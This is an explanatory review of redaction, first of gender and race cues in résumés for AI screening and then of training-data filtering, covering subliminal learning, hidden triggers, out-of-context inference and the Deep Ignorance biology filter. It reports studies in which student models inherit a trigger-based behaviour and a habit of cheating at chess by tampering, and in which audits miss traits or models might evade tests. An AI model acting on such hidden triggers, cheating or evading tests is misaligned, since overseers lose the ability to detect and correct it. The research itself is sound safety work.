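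The redaction hardly changed the ratios between groups' chances of a high rating, and a classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. The model may have used those remaining clues. But the groups may also have differed in experience or in how well they answered the interview questions, in which case fair ratings would produce similar ratios. When the researchers swapped the names and pronouns in a separate test, several models moderately favoured women and minority candidates. Redaction removes that effect, even if it is too small to change the overall ratios much.

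*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) used a much larger dataset of 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, with each applicant's gender and whether they got a callback. Parasurama and Sedoc matched men and women with similar experience, education and skills. A simple model that counts words then predicted gender with an AUC of 0.85. Removing names and contact details lowered it to 0.78, and removing words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well did not lower it further. A stronger language model could still predict gender from the redacted résumés with an AUC of 0.82. Information about gender is spread throughout the text of a real résumé, whereas in the Singapore résumés it was only in the hobbies, activities and volunteering, where the researchers had put it.

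### What deeper redaction costs

Parasurama and Sedoc went on to delete the words that the stronger model relied on most.

| Predictive words deleted | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

They also trained a model to predict callbacks and tested it on the same résumés as more words were removed. It lost no accuracy until the AUC for predicting gender had fallen to about 0.7, but it was useless by the time gender was almost completely hidden, because words that reveal gender can also describe someone's work. For example, "forklift" and "mechanical" pointed to men, while "receptionist" and "pediatric" pointed to women.

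The true trade-off could be better or worse than these figures suggest. The researchers did not retrain the gender model after each deletion. A retrained model might find clues that the old one did not use, as the attackers did against Elazar and Goldberg's encoder, so the redacted résumés probably reveal more about gender than the table shows. The researchers apparently did not retrain the callback model either, and a model trained on redacted résumés might predict callbacks more accurately. If recruiters had favoured men, some of the accuracy would have been lost only because the model stopped copying that preference.

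Deciding what to delete requires a view of which information is legitimate to use. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) separates the influence of race or gender through education and work experience, which it treats as potentially justified by the job, from the influence through names and addresses, which it treats as unacceptable. Much of a résumé's wording is harder to classify this way than a name is.

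In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added male or female names, titles and pronouns to 2,484 anonymised résumés, along with typically male or female descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Five models estimated salaries that were 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions. The researchers then tested the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés, using four models in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. Removing the name would therefore leave much of the gap. But a technical lead and a people manager may do different work, so a model that estimates different salaries for them isn't necessarily responding to gender.

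Deleting whole sections is simpler than deciding which words to remove. In the Singapore résumés, it would make all 40 variants identical and remove the advantage that models gave to fuller résumés. An employer could delete hobbies, and languages when the job needs only one, while losing little useful information. Deleting volunteering and activities would lose more, because an applicant with little paid experience may have no other way to show that they have led a team. Removing that line from everyone's résumé would hurt them more than someone with ten years of work to describe.

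## Training data filtered to keep out an unwanted trait

Developers of language models also redact on a much larger scale than deleting a line from a résumé. They remove documents from the training data so that a model never learns, for example, a dangerous technique or a habit of deceiving people. This training-time redaction targets a trait of the model itself rather than a fact about a person it judges.

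### A preference passed on in numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can acquire a trait from training data even after a filter has removed every mention of it. They used a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell a language model that it loved owls. This model, the teacher, then continued short lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name owls.

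Replications show that the strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had told to love cats. A student trained with every weight free to change named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. Another, trained with a low-rank adapter that let each weight matrix change in only one direction, named cats 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the unrestricted student also acquired the preference strongly.

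Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while the student still wrote coherently, so the 87% shows the effect's possible strength rather than its usual strength. But their results correct the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that the effect depends on low-rank adapters. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every adapter, and too little data for the unrestricted student.

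*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined this more closely with Pythia, a family of small language models. Some versions of Pythia differ only in their initial random weights or in the order of their training data. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They trained control students the same way on numbers from a model without the preference.

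| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. The last column overstates the typical gain in the lower rows because it includes only students that beat every control. Even so, far more students beat the controls than chance would produce, so a shared start is not strictly necessary, though without one the effect is usually negligible rather than large.

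### One gradient step

A theorem in Cloud and colleagues' paper explains why a shared start matters. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights when it acquires the trait. Let J be a table of how much each output that the student will imitate changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the student's first step towards matching those outputs as

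student's step ∝ JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows how far the two point the same way:

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. The step points partly in the same direction as that change whenever the outputs reveal any of it. This is true even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

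A toy model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its preference for owls is 2a − b, and the number it writes is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 2 and lowers b by 1, so its preference rises by 5 and its number rises by 1. The student trains only to match the number. Because a and b affect the number equally, this training raises each by 0.5. The student's preference for owls then rises by 0.5, a tenth of the teacher's gain. In a different model, where the preference for owls is b − 2a, the same student training would lower it by 0.5.

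Zhang and Chen point out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the later steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to copy three extra outputs, which stood for no digit, on images of random noise. It classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. 78% of its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. Developers could use this as a remedy only if they already knew which trait to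 remove and could measure it.

The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher only received a system prompt and had the same weights as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The system prompt shifts the model's internal representations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the resulting numbers teaches the student a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt did not learn the shift.

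Their account also predicts which preferences will transfer. The team tried 16 animals, adding each animal's direction to an untrained Qwen model. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, this never made the model name the animal, and the student did not pick up those preferences either.

### How the signal differs from a proxy

In the example of the employer and the school, attendance was a proxy because most members of the group really had gone to that school, and anyone with the records could discover this. The connection between owls and the number 654 exists only inside a particular model, where a change that favours owls also happens to make some numbers slightly more likely. A person who reads the numbers will find no sign of owls in them, and a different model trained on them usually learns little about owls.

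*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in the replies destroys the signal. Filtering the replies by meaning therefore targets the wrong property.

But a signal without meaning can still be detectable. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies. They then took replies from the original model and replaced every number with a random draw that matched those frequencies. These artificial sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Someone with samples from the unbiased model could presumably detect such a difference in frequencies and learn that something had changed the teacher, though not that it was a liking for elephants.

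*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes ways to identify the trait with access to the models. Its own method uses the changes in the student's weights, while other researchers have recovered the trait from the training data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. Unlike a word filter, these methods use a model to examine the data or the student.

When the teacher writes ordinary prose, some of the leakage may have a more familiar cause, which is that the filter misses a proxy for the trait. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a teacher is told to favour a target such as the United Kingdom and then answers everyday questions. A language model that knows the target removes any answer with even a subtle hint of it. The preference still passes to students, including those from other model families. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference that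 people and models could often identify by reading the answers, so at least part of the signal is an ordinary proxy.

### Skills, triggers and missed tests

A favourite animal is a harmless trait that a single sentence in a prompt can produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated behaviour also transfers. They trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, after a filter had removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions. When the researchers trained only both models' attention layers, which relate words to one another, the student reached 59.8%.

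Another teacher model was trained to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained on number sequences containing no names and no French, but replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. An employer who searched such training data for gendered words would find nothing, yet a model trained on it would still treat women differently.

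In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its likeliest next tokens (words, digits or parts of them), which contain more information than the numbers it wrote. The set-up is realistic, because companies often use such probabilities to train a small model to imitate a larger one, but it makes transfer easier than training on text alone.

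Testing the student can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who used either of the last two setups would probably have passed the model. An auditor can also test for the wrong trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

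A trait can pass to a student model even if the student never trains on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a hidden trait only scored the student's answers, and the student still acquired the trait through the scores. Filtering the answers would not have removed it. The most direct protection is to keep the trait out of the model that writes or grades the training data, much as applicants can leave their name out of the prompt when a model writes their résumé.

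### Facts that the data only imply

A filter can also miss facts that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues asked whether a model could work out a fact from hints scattered over many training examples. They invented labels such as "City 50337" for five well-known cities and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each, using approximate distances and directions between the city and other places. They used only places at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example identified the city.

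The trained model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, name its country and describe its food, without seeing the distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. Other models learned whether a coin was biased from individual flips, or learned a function from pairs of its inputs and outputs. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about a different label. In all five kinds of task, it gave the right answer more often for the correct label.

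The models were far from reliable, especially on complicated functions. The tests also made inference easier than ordinary training data would, where the hints might be a few sentences among billions. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar city, which is easier than reconstructing knowledge that a filter has removed. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks given to both, and both models are now very old, so the experiment probably understates what current models can infer.

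### A filter that kept knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence that filtering can work. They tried to keep a language model from learning about areas of biology that someone could misuse. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then decided which of the others to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

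The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list caught, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed in that phase to 5%, so the list alone caught many documents that the classifier labeled harmless.

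Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, close to the unfiltered model's score of roughly 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

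The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on 300 million tokens about it, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo one of these safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The same articles did not restore any knowledge of the subject in the filtered models, because those models had never learned it. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, although collecting suitable text could be expensive.

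These models also provide indirect evidence about whether a model can reconstruct filtered knowledge from scattered hints. The filter left general biology in the training data, and the models evidently did not work out the missing knowledge from it. However, they were small and answered without reasoning first. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a model as capable as the best ones of 2026.

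Filtering did not stop a model from using the information when someone supplied it. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions from summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented much of this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both trained further on the subject and given a summary in the prompt. A model that can search the web could find such summaries itself, so filtering mainly limits what the model can say from memory.

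### Facts and dispositions

Filtering has worked less well against dispositions, such as a tendency to insult people or to comply with harmful requests. In two earlier studies discussed by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training than models that had seen the text. One explanation is that a model must recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to dispositions but not to facts. A model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, but it can be rude or obliging without having read any particular one.

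*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about badly behaved AI. The study removed discussion of AI from the training data and, separately, added artificial documents that portrayed AI more positively. Filtering added little once the positive documents were included, and its benefit shrank after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. These results suggest that adding good examples is a more efficient way to change a disposition than removing bad ones, though they don't show that filtering alone is useless.

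One experiment on subliminal learning found a similar difference. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary rule that the student could not already have learned. A student trained on the teacher's filtered text learned the format of the answers but nothing about the rule. When the training data also included the teacher's probabilities, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. Preferences had passed through filtered text much more easily, probably because the student already had some representation of cats or owls and training only had to make it favour them.

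Some dispositions depend on what the model knows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests removing documents about how developers test and monitor models, since a model would find it harder to evade a test it has never read about. This could work the same way as the biology filter, as long as the model cannot infer the test from other documents or look it up.

Filtering is therefore most useful for keeping out specific facts that a model could learn only from a small, recognisable set of documents. It does much less to prevent a disposition that the model could also learn from the remaining text. When another model wrote the data, a closely related student model can acquire a trait even after a filter has removed every reference to it.
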